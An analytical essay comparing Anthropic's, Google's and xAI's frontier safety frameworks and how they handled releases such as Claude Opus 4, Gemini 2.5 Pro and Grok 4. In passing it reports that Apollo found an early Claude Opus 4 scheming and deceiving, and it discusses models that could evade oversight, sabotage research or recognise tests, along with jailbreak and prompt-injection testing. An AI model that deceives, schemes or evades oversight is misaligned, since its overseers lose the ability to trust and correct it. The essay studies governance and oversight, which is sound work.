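The procedure began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had assessed in full. A model met that description if automated tests indicated that its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at other times. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

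In a full assessment, staff first identified the most likely and most harmful ways things could go wrong, and argued that they had missed no substantial risk. They then ran tests designed to give strong evidence that the model lacked the skills to cause those harms. They had to test versions without safety training, because an attacker might steal the weights or find a way past the model's refusals. They also had to estimate informally how much the results would rise with further training and better techniques before the next round of testing. Ideally, the assessment took about a month.

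In the capability report, Anthropic set out its findings, made what it calls an affirmative case that the model was still far enough from each threshold, and recommended what to do about deployment. Anthropic acknowledged that safety cases inspired the format, but the argument covered only the company's own thresholds.

The affirmative case replaced the fixed tests of 2023, which would have put a model in ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a published set of tasks. Anthropic said it made the change because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Outsiders who saw a score on a fixed test could tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, although Anthropic could still decide that the test had been too strict. Under version 2, the outcome depended on whether two executives found an argument convincing, but an inconclusive assessment now counted against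 the model.

### Two executives, a board and a trust

The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They made the "ultimate determination" of whether staff had proved their case and settled any question about release. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024.

If the two executives approved a release, they had to share their decision, the report and any comments on it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". The policy gave neither body a vote on the release. The board approved changes to the policy, and the Trust advised on them. Staff and outside experts could comment on a capability report, but their comments were mainly meant to improve later assessments. For high-stakes decisions, Anthropic wrote only that the two executives would "likely"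 ask for comments before deciding.

Anthropic presents the Trust as an independent body that helps hold the company to account, and its main power is over who sits on the board. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely cites a TIME report that the Trust would appoint three of the five directors by November 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic's website still listed only four directors, and the company had not answered Lovely's question about this when the article appeared. Even if the Trust had chosen most of the board, it would have had no formal power under the policy to stop a particular model.

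Anthropic's default was stricter than OpenAI's. If the two executives rejected the affirmative case, or staff did not write one, the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards only after a finding that the model has reached High. Anthropic's procedure could still fail if the executives accepted a poor argument, because the policy gave nobody a way to overrule them.

The Responsible Scaling Officer approved releases, interpreted the policy where it was ambiguous, and received anonymous reports from staff who thought the company had broken it, duties that many organisations would divide among several people. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to a board member. Anthropic promised to investigate reports and protect the people who made them from retaliation. The officer had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk, but could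 leave trivial ones to a quarterly summary.

Anthropic also promised an outside review about once a year. The reviewer would check whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether it had made the right decisions. In March 2026 the company published updated rules for reporting breaches, which added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

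### If the safeguards are not ready

A model that needed ASL-3 protection also needed a safeguards report for each of the two standards, deployment and security. For deployment, staff had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model, and that the company would find and repair any weakness quickly. For security, they had to show that the company was "highly protected" against most thieves, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. The same two executives decided whether the reports were good enough, informed the board and the Trust, and reapproved the safeguards at least once a year. Staff also had to show that the model did not need protections beyond ASL-3.

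If Anthropic could not meet the standard immediately, the two executives could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" but were quicker to set up. For example, the company might block certain answers, switch to a weaker model for questions about biology, or move the weights to an isolated network. Among measures that were safe enough, it would choose those that changed the least for customers.

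If interim measures also fell short, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model from use and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. The company expected that it would rarely need to take these steps.

The main commitment was less absolute than it sounded, because interim measures allowed Anthropic to keep selling a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before those safeguards existed, as long as the two executives considered the measures equivalent. The company promised to act "promptly", but the policy set no deadline for replacing the interim measures with the full standard.

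A footnote contained an exit clause that applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic then "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

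This reversed the position Anthropic took in 2023, when it wrote that other developers' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. The clause was also looser than the one OpenAI adopted in April 2025, because Anthropic could act on a forecast of what a rival would do and did not have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Any developer can argue that it adds little risk, so several could lower their safeguards one after another until the combined increase in risk was large.

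### The lapses of the first year

When Anthropic introduced version 2 of the policy, it disclosed that it had reviewed its compliance with version 1 while rewriting it and had found four shortfalls.

Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with ones it considered better, although on one reading of its policy it should have amended the policy first. Some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

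Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the three days, which staff used to improve the tests. The missing techniques and the missing buffer were more serious. A model tested without those techniques can look weaker than it would be if an attacker used it, and the buffer was meant to make it safe to continue training between tests. An internal capability report had recorded the missing techniques, so the decision-makers could at least have known about them.

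Most of the remedies loosened the rules. Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of tests to six months and stopped specifying tests in advance. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It tightened its practice only for the missing techniques, by tracking such gaps systematically.

Each change has a reasonable defence. Anthropic found, for instance, that testing every three months left staff too little time to improve the tests. But a company that relaxes a requirement after missing it can then comply without doing any better. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing lapses that outsiders would probably never have discovered. It says none of them involved a model that the policy required it to hold back.

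### Why Claude Opus 4 received ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, but it had begun preparing after launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to need only ASL-2 protection. But according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold, so it decided to give its next top model ASL-3 safeguards even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready early and start learning how to run them.

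The tests strengthened the case because Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from it saw more worrying behaviour, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-2, improved less and did not come near the threshold. In an interview that Lovely quotes, Kaplan told TIME that someone could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this might be possible.

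None of this established that the model had reached the threshold. Stand-in tasks cover only parts of making a weapon, and outperforming an earlier model does not show how much a model would help a novice. Anthropic wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold, and it was still assessing Claude Opus 4 on launch day. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had not ruled out that ASL-2 was enough. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the extra protections if they proved unnecessary.

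Version 2.2 of the policy required ASL-3 safeguards for the release because the assessment was unfinished and nobody could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. The alternative was to delay the release until Anthropic had an answer. The company's announcement nevertheless called the decision to apply the safeguards proactive and noted that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". The release counts as a kept commitment, provided that the safeguards met the standard. Anthropic did not have to hold the model back because it had prepared the safeguards in time, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent two months later.

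The same rule later proved harder to apply to AI research. In February 2026, while version 2.2 was still in force, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model would engage in sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report included some of the same material as the written case that crossing the threshold would have required.

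### The safeguards and the published record

Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that a model would help an attacker mainly through many exchanges over a long project. The company therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably bypass a model's protections on question after question. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

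The main barrier was a set of "Constitutional Classifiers", separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that divides uses into prohibited ones, plainly harmless ones, and ones that might be legitimate but could also help a weapons project. It then generated artificial examples of each. Slower monitors check conversations afterwards for attacks the classifiers missed. A bounty programme rewards outsiders who find universal jailbreaks.

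When someone reports a new attack, Anthropic has a language model write many variants of it and trains a classifier on them, aiming to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For those other weapons, Anthropic relied more on older measures, such as training the model to refuse. Testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company had identified remedies for them. It wrote that its first attempt at ASL-3 would "almost certainly not be perfect".

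Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access then expires automatically. A less common measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a low limit makes them hard to steal unnoticed. If they took up 1,000 gigabytes and no more than 1 gigabyte could leave each hour, copying them out would take nearly six weeks. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to need time to reach rates low enough to make theft very difficult.

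Anthropic had anticipated in its policy that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would work on security, and it reported 5.2 per cent. It also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as a next step, which implies that some remained at launch.

The activation report has two tables that match the measures Anthropic adopted to the policy's criteria, but it contains much less about the decision. Anthropic gives its reasons in about a page, without test scores, and writes "we decided" where the policy assigns the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It does not describe any objections from staff or outside experts, or say when the board and the Trust received the documents. It states that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protection but does not explain why. The policy promised the public only summaries, so these gaps do not show a breach, but they make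 it hard to check from the report whether the two executives followed the prescribed steps.

Some warnings also had no formal place in the procedure. A comment under Lovely's article quotes Apollo, an outside evaluator, as advising against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. The commenter thought it strange that Anthropic had not asked Apollo to test the final version too. Version 2.2 had no threshold for deception, and it required a written case about misaligned goals only at AI R&D-4. Such advice could influence the executives, but it did not trigger the commitment to withhold a model.

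### Two promises that changed before the release

Critics accused Anthropic of weakening its policy on two points, the security standard and the preparations for ASL-4. The successive versions changed as follows:

| Version | Limits of ASL-3 security | Preparation for ASL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | States should be unable to steal the weights without significant expense | Define ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign tests before training an ASL-3 model |
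| 2.0, October 2024 | Excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten groups with state-level resources, and highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Add ASL-4 thresholds to the policy, and assess a model against them before deploying it if it has passed an ASL-3 threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | As before | Reconsider the thresholds whenever a model moves to stronger safeguards; CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 added |
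| 2.2, May 2025 | Also excludes all "sophisticated" insiders and all insiders working for a state | As in March |

Another commenter on Lovely's article accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security requirements about a week earlier. Lovely agreed and considered this the more significant retreat. The policy's wording supports the accusation. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to controls against "most insider risk". Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release, required protection only against "basic" insiders.

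The new definitions classify insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights. A basic insider has no access to these systems. Anyone who has permanent access, or can request temporary access, counts as sophisticated, however little they know about hacking. The standard therefore did not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic called this a minor revision and defended it in the policy's changelog. It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, and that the main concern at AI R&D-4 is sabotage by the model itself, which does not require anyone to steal it.

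The argument about CBRN-3 is weaker than it looks, because a single employee could publish stolen weights and give any number of people an unguarded model. In the activation report, Anthropic wrote that theft would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" on which its threat model depends. However, the rule about a colleague's approval applies to these privileged employees, so the actual protection may have changed little. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard on 22 May. If it could not, it complied only because it had changed the standard the week before.

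Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 standard more in October 2024, when it excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. The changelog describes that revision as a clarification.

Lovely's article is mainly about the older promise on ASL-4. In 2023 Anthropic reasoned that it could not sensibly define every future level at once, so it would define each one before it was needed. It promised "to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". Version 2.2 contained no such evaluations when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protection.

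A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. That reply is only partly right, because the revision, version 2.0, still included a promise to add ASL-4 thresholds and test models against them. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped the general commitment to define each level in advance. It explained in the changelog that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so the commitment would add needless complexity.

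After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The policy does define the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds. Lovely replied that Anthropic had originally also promised detailed tests for warning signs, which the policy still lacked.

Anthropic did give some notice that it had dropped the promise. A marked-up copy of the policy, which the company had linked from its website, showed the change, and Lovely later amended the article to acknowledge this. However, the summary on the web page described the March revision as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the promise it replaced. The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, since changes needed board approval and consultation with the Trust, but those steps do not ensure that the public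 notices a change.

Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the old promise, since it had never determined that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The 2023 wording gives that defence little support, because the duty to define ASL-4 arose as soon as a model set off the ASL-3 warning tests, which Anthropic had deliberately set below the dangerous level. Nobody outside the company knows whether Claude Opus 4 would have set them off. The release did not breach the old promise, which was no longer in force by May 2025. If it had still applied and the model had set off the warning tests, Anthropic would have had to settle its tests for ASL-4 before training the model any further. Under version 2.2, it could choose those tests while assessing the finished model.

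## Late and missing reports: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

OpenAI and Anthropic each published their reasons on the day they released ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4. Google and xAI did not do this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, two of the leading models of 2025. A developer that releases a model without a safety report may have made no assessment, kept the results private, or published them only after people had started using the model. In the first case, its decision procedure failed. In the other two, the people who approved the release may still have had the evidence they needed, but nobody else could check.

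Publishing a report on launch day proves that the report existed by then, but it gives outsiders no say in the release, because the developer has already decided. A report published a month later could describe work that staff did before or after the release, and readers have to take the developer's word for when they did it.

### Three months of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. It claimed that the model beat its rivals on standard benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the announcement did not mention safety. By early April, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to its hundreds of millions of free users.

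Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted six pages, while TIME counted eight. The card had only a brief section on safety tests. An AI governance expert quoted by Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and that a full technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available.

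Google published more detailed results on 28 April in a 17-page update, concluding that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. A longer report came out in late June, about three months after the release. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), states that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels, its version of capability thresholds.

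Google says that it tested the model first and published the results afterwards. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests, and Google told Fortune (2025) the same a few days later. No evidence has emerged that this was untrue, so the evidence supports a charge of late publication but not of a missing assessment. However, the first detailed results appeared 34 days after the release, so outsiders cannot confirm how much of the testing came before it. At least one part came later, since Google told TIME that it gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, only after 25 March.

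### The dispute over what counts as deployment

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google on 29 August 2025 of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI organised their open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and the list later grew to 63 names. They cited Google's commitments to test models before deploying them, to be open with the public about the tests, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders had played.

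Google had already defended itself in April, when Doshi told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because it was an experimental release. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that Google would publish the card when the production version was ready. The parliamentarians replied that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". One of them, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail.

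The parliamentarians have the stronger argument. "Experimental" describes how finished a product is, but the risk of misuse depends on how capable the model is and who can use it. The label might have fitted a trial with a few hundred testers, but it hardly fits a model released to every free user.

The late card did not clearly break the wording of the Seoul commitments, because they set no date for publication. Google could say that it assessed the model before deploying it and reported the results later, which is all the text literally requires. But that reading leaves the promise with little purpose, since the public needs to know about a model's dangers while people are using it, so it seems fair to say that Google broke the spirit of the promise. Google had also promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish reports on major new models, and Fortune considered that promise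 broken too.

Google has a weaker case on outside testing. Under the commitments, it promised to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved, "if at all", so it should have said so even if it had used no outside testers. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* lists the occasions on which Google did not explain this. In April, Google would not tell Fortune whether the UK institute had taken part. The update of 28 April mentioned "third party external testers", but neither it nor the later technical reports named them. Google left the question unanswered for five months, until it told TIME in August that the testers were the UK institute and three private organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

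Google replied to the letter that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said its models undergo checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" during development, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Readers would probably take this to mean that the institute had checked the model before its public release, but it had not. The commitments call for companies to consider outside tests only "as appropriate", so the institute's late access was not in itself a clear breach.

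Other developers used similar labels in 2025. Nolan reports that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after the tool went on sale in February, the same delay as Google's first card. A developer that decides for itself what counts as a frontier model or a real deployment can usually find a reason why its duty to report has not begun.

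The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as public access, to name the outside testers and the dates of their work for every model, and to publish a timetable for its safety reports. They did not insist on launch-day reports. Under a strict launch-day rule, staff may rush the tests to finish the report in time, as OpenAI's staff reportedly did with GPT-4o. A deadline of, say, 30 days after release would ease that pressure, and outsiders would still know when a report was overdue. But publication would no longer prove that the report existed before the release.

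### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), dated 4 February 2025, was in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was based on critical capability levels, the minimum capabilities at which a model could enable severe harm if no protections were added. In the biological and chemical domain, for example, a model reached the level if it could help someone with few resources carry out scientific procedures and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. A model reached one of the AI research levels if it could substantially accelerate AI progress, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024.

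Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to each critical level. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, which Google sets so that a model below it is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Anthropic's sixfold buffer of 2023 had the same purpose, but Google publishes no such number. *Gemini 2.5* puts the alert thresholds "significantly below" the critical levels, while the glossary of April 2026 puts them "marginally earlier". This may be only a change in wording, but a smaller gap between the alert threshold and the critical level would mean a later warning.

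When a model sets off an alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Under version 2.0, the plan needed approval from "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The wording doesn't specify which council had to approve a given plan or what happened if two disagreed.

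If the model had actually reached a critical level for misuse, staff also had to write a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A governance body then had to find the safety case adequate before release. Google has changed the scope of this review twice:

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document for a model at a critical level | Safety case | Safety case | Assessment of the remaining risk, supplemented by a safety case |
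| Deployments that must wait for the review | "General availability" | All external ones; large-scale internal ones if the level concerns AI research | All external ones; high-risk internal ones if the level concerns AI research |
| Reviewer | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Councils named | Three, as examples of who approves response plans | None | None |
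| Further development | The response plan "may involve" a hold | No mention of a hold | No mention of a hold |

The meaning of "general availability" matters to the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the April 2025 model card, Google used "generally available" for a stage the model had not yet reached, although anyone could already use it. If the phrase had the same meaning in the framework, Google could have released a model at a critical level to the whole public as an experiment or a preview, without the review. Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the critical levels, so the framework gave Google no reason to withhold it. The framework also did not require a public report on the model.

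Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) closed this gap by requiring the review before any "external deployment". It also extended the review to large-scale internal deployment of models that can greatly speed up AI research. Google wrote on its website that using such models widely inside the company "can also pose risk", partly because they may take unintended actions.

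Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, was still current on Google's website in late July 2026. It defines an external deployment as any release to people or organisations outside Google. Staff may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, which must be a small, private release to particular groups, if the reviewers would accept the risk even from a model at a critical level. A release like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 would clearly count as an external deployment and not qualify for the exception. Google has in effect accepted the parliamentarians' definition for its internal reviews, but it has not met their request for a timetable. The framework says only that Google "aims" to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

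Version 3.1 also adds "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could undermine human control. Google must periodically assess this risk, including from high-risk internal uses such as building security systems or automating AI research.

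Under versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework, Google by default may not release a model that has reached a critical level unless someone has reviewed its safety case. Unlike Anthropic, however, Google does not require staff to prove that a model is well short of the threshold. If the assessment indicates that the model has not reached a critical level, the framework treats the risk as acceptable. It does not specify what happens if the assessment is inconclusive.

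Google's commitments also have broad exceptions. When reviewers judge the remaining risk of misuse, they may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker protections, because Google's release would then add little danger. OpenAI has an exception based on the same reasoning, but it must announce the change and stay stricter than the rival, while Google does not have to do either. Google can also accept less than the recommended security if its protections match those on comparable models elsewhere, or if it considers the benefits of releasing the weights greater than the risks. The misuse review does not cover internal use or further training.

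It has also become harder to tell who decides. In version 3.1, Google covers governance in a single paragraph, describing its responsibilities as "clearly defined" but naming no person or committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the new levels and stronger security but called this section thin. In a responsibility report, Google (2026) writes that Google DeepMind's "Launch Review forum" approves model releases. The forum may be the framework's "appropriate governance function", or it may act on another body's finding. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), published two months after version 3.0, still listed the three councils from version 2.0 as Google's decision bodies.

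### A cybersecurity alert

Google's models have triggered its alerts since Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2025, the company's review of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, found that the model might have reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* said this meant the model could significantly help attackers with few resources, but that describes the critical level, which is above the alert threshold.

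More is known about what Google did after Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google published a separate framework report on that model in November 2025, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. Because of the alert, it also ran additional cyber tests on the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to a passage from the February 2026 model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. It also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and Google wrote that it would "continue to deploy mitigations".

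The alert led to more testing, as the framework intends, but it did not oblige Google to hold either model back, so neither release tested a withholding commitment. Since April 2026, Google's response plan for an alert may also include "updating the alert threshold" if Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still distant from the critical level. That is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but a developer could also change the threshold because its models keep crossing it. Since Google does not publish a numerical buffer, outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

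### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was slower than Google at each stage. It had signed the Seoul commitments but had only a draft framework by the deadline of February 2025. It promised a final version within three months and missed that date too. In July it launched Grok 4 without a system card, so at launch the public had neither a finished policy nor a report on the model.

xAI's final framework and a model card for Grok 4 are both dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the launch. But on 29 August TIME reported that xAI had not yet released any safety report for the model. Either xAI posted the card later than its date suggests, or it posted the card so quietly that journalists missed it.

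For Grok 4, too, the fault the evidence establishes is that the company published the model card after the release. The card contains test results, so xAI did assess the model at some point, but a document from August cannot show that the people who approved the July launch had those results. xAI's lapse is worse than Google's delay because xAI had only a draft framework when it launched Grok 4. Google had published its rules in February 2025, so outsiders could judge the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro against them.

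xAI was quicker with its next model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) carries the date 19 September, the day of the launch. It reports that the model answered 8 to 10 per cent of the requests in AgentHarm, a test that asks AI agents to carry out harmful tasks. In AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can take control of an agent, attackers succeeded in at most 3 per cent of attempts.

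The card also describes xAI's main safeguard, which is to tell the model to refuse when a user clearly intends serious harm, with particular emphasis on requests about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. xAI found that putting this policy in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, greatly reduced harmful answers. The policy is weak against careful attackers, who would not reveal their intent. xAI acknowledges that a model often cannot distinguish malice from curiosity.

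Outsiders can learn something about the model from these figures, but not who judged them good enough for a release. Future of Life Institute found no oversight body in xAI's framework. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) counted xAI among five companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks, but warned that such frameworks sometimes still lack "clear decision authority". Without a named decision body, outsiders cannot tell, even from a report published on time, whether anyone with the power to stop the release had read it.

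## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026

Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to withhold a model if it could neither show that the model was well short of a dangerous capability nor provide the stronger safeguards that capability required. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this rule. Anthropic now publishes more about its models' risks, but in most circumstances its policy no longer requires it to pause.

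### The old clauses and the new ones

In version 3.0, Anthropic sorts safety measures into two columns. One is its "plan as a company", which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other lists "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low if every leading developer followed them. Anthropic moved most of version 2's requirements for the higher capability thresholds into the recommendations, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

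| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A published explanation of whether the benefits of the models justify the risks |
| Model that helps novices make known weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Company plan: maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
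| Model that helps expert teams make new weapons | Probably ASL-4 safeguards | Company plan: protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use. Recommendation: protection against well-resourced attackers |
| Model that might sabotage its developer's work | A written case about misaligned goals, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Company plan: describe the risk in public. Recommendation: a "strong argument" that sabotage will not happen |
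| Model that greatly speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Company plan: security research and close monitoring of internal AI work. Recommendation: security against the strongest states |
| Inconclusive tests | The model needs the safeguards | No fixed consequence |
| Safeguards not ready | Interim measures, or withdrawal of the model and a pause in training | A delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |

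Anthropic has changed its basic standard from keeping risk acceptable to weighing risks against benefits. It promises to admit when a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", but it can still release that model if it thinks doing so will bring the world more benefit than harm.

Anthropic's firmest remaining commitment from the old framework is to keep the ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical misuse. It writes that it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time", but does not specify what happens to a model if those measures fail. The weapons thresholds no longer mention radiological or nuclear weapons.

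### When Anthropic would still delay a model

An appendix to version 3.0 still contains two promises to delay, both concerning a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Some press reports made the change sound more complete than it was. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, for example, reported that explicit references to pausing had gone.

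Under one promise, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the other, if competitors have such models, or soon will, and there is "strong evidence" that all of them can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic must delay its own model until it at least matches their overall level of protection. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay its model.

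Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model and needs twelve months to contain its risks. If the nearest rival is nine months behind, Anthropic must wait, but that duty ends when the rival catches up, before the safety work is complete. If two rivals already have equally capable models and both can show that theirs are safe, Anthropic must hold its model back until its own is as well protected, but it may go ahead if only one of them can show this.

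The policy does not require Anthropic to delay a model during a close race with a careless competitor, which is when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. It also does not require a delay for a model that is dangerous only because it can help people make biological weapons, since that ability alone does not make the model "highly capable".

Version 3 also reverses the effect of uncertainty. Doubt about a model led to stronger safeguards under version 2, whereas doubt about competitors tends to remove the duty to delay under version 3, because both promises depend on clear or strong evidence about those competitors. Anthropic expects to lack this information often and have to use its best judgement. Under version 2, a reckless competitor mattered only through an exit clause, as it still does under OpenAI's framework.

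### Risk Reports

Anthropic has replaced the capability report on each new model with Risk Reports, which cover all its public models together and appear every three to six months. The reports also cover some models that only staff use, including any that carry out large-scale research without human involvement.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what its tests found, and how well its protections work. It estimates the remaining risk and states whether it has crossed a threshold and whether it meets its own recommendations to the industry. It also explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must report missed safety goals, changes to its safeguards, and any decisions since the last report to start using a risky model internally.

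The reports are far more detailed than Anthropic's one-page explanation of its decision on Claude Opus 4. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the part on misaligned models alone runs to more than 60 pages and looks much like a safety case. The argument has eight main claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

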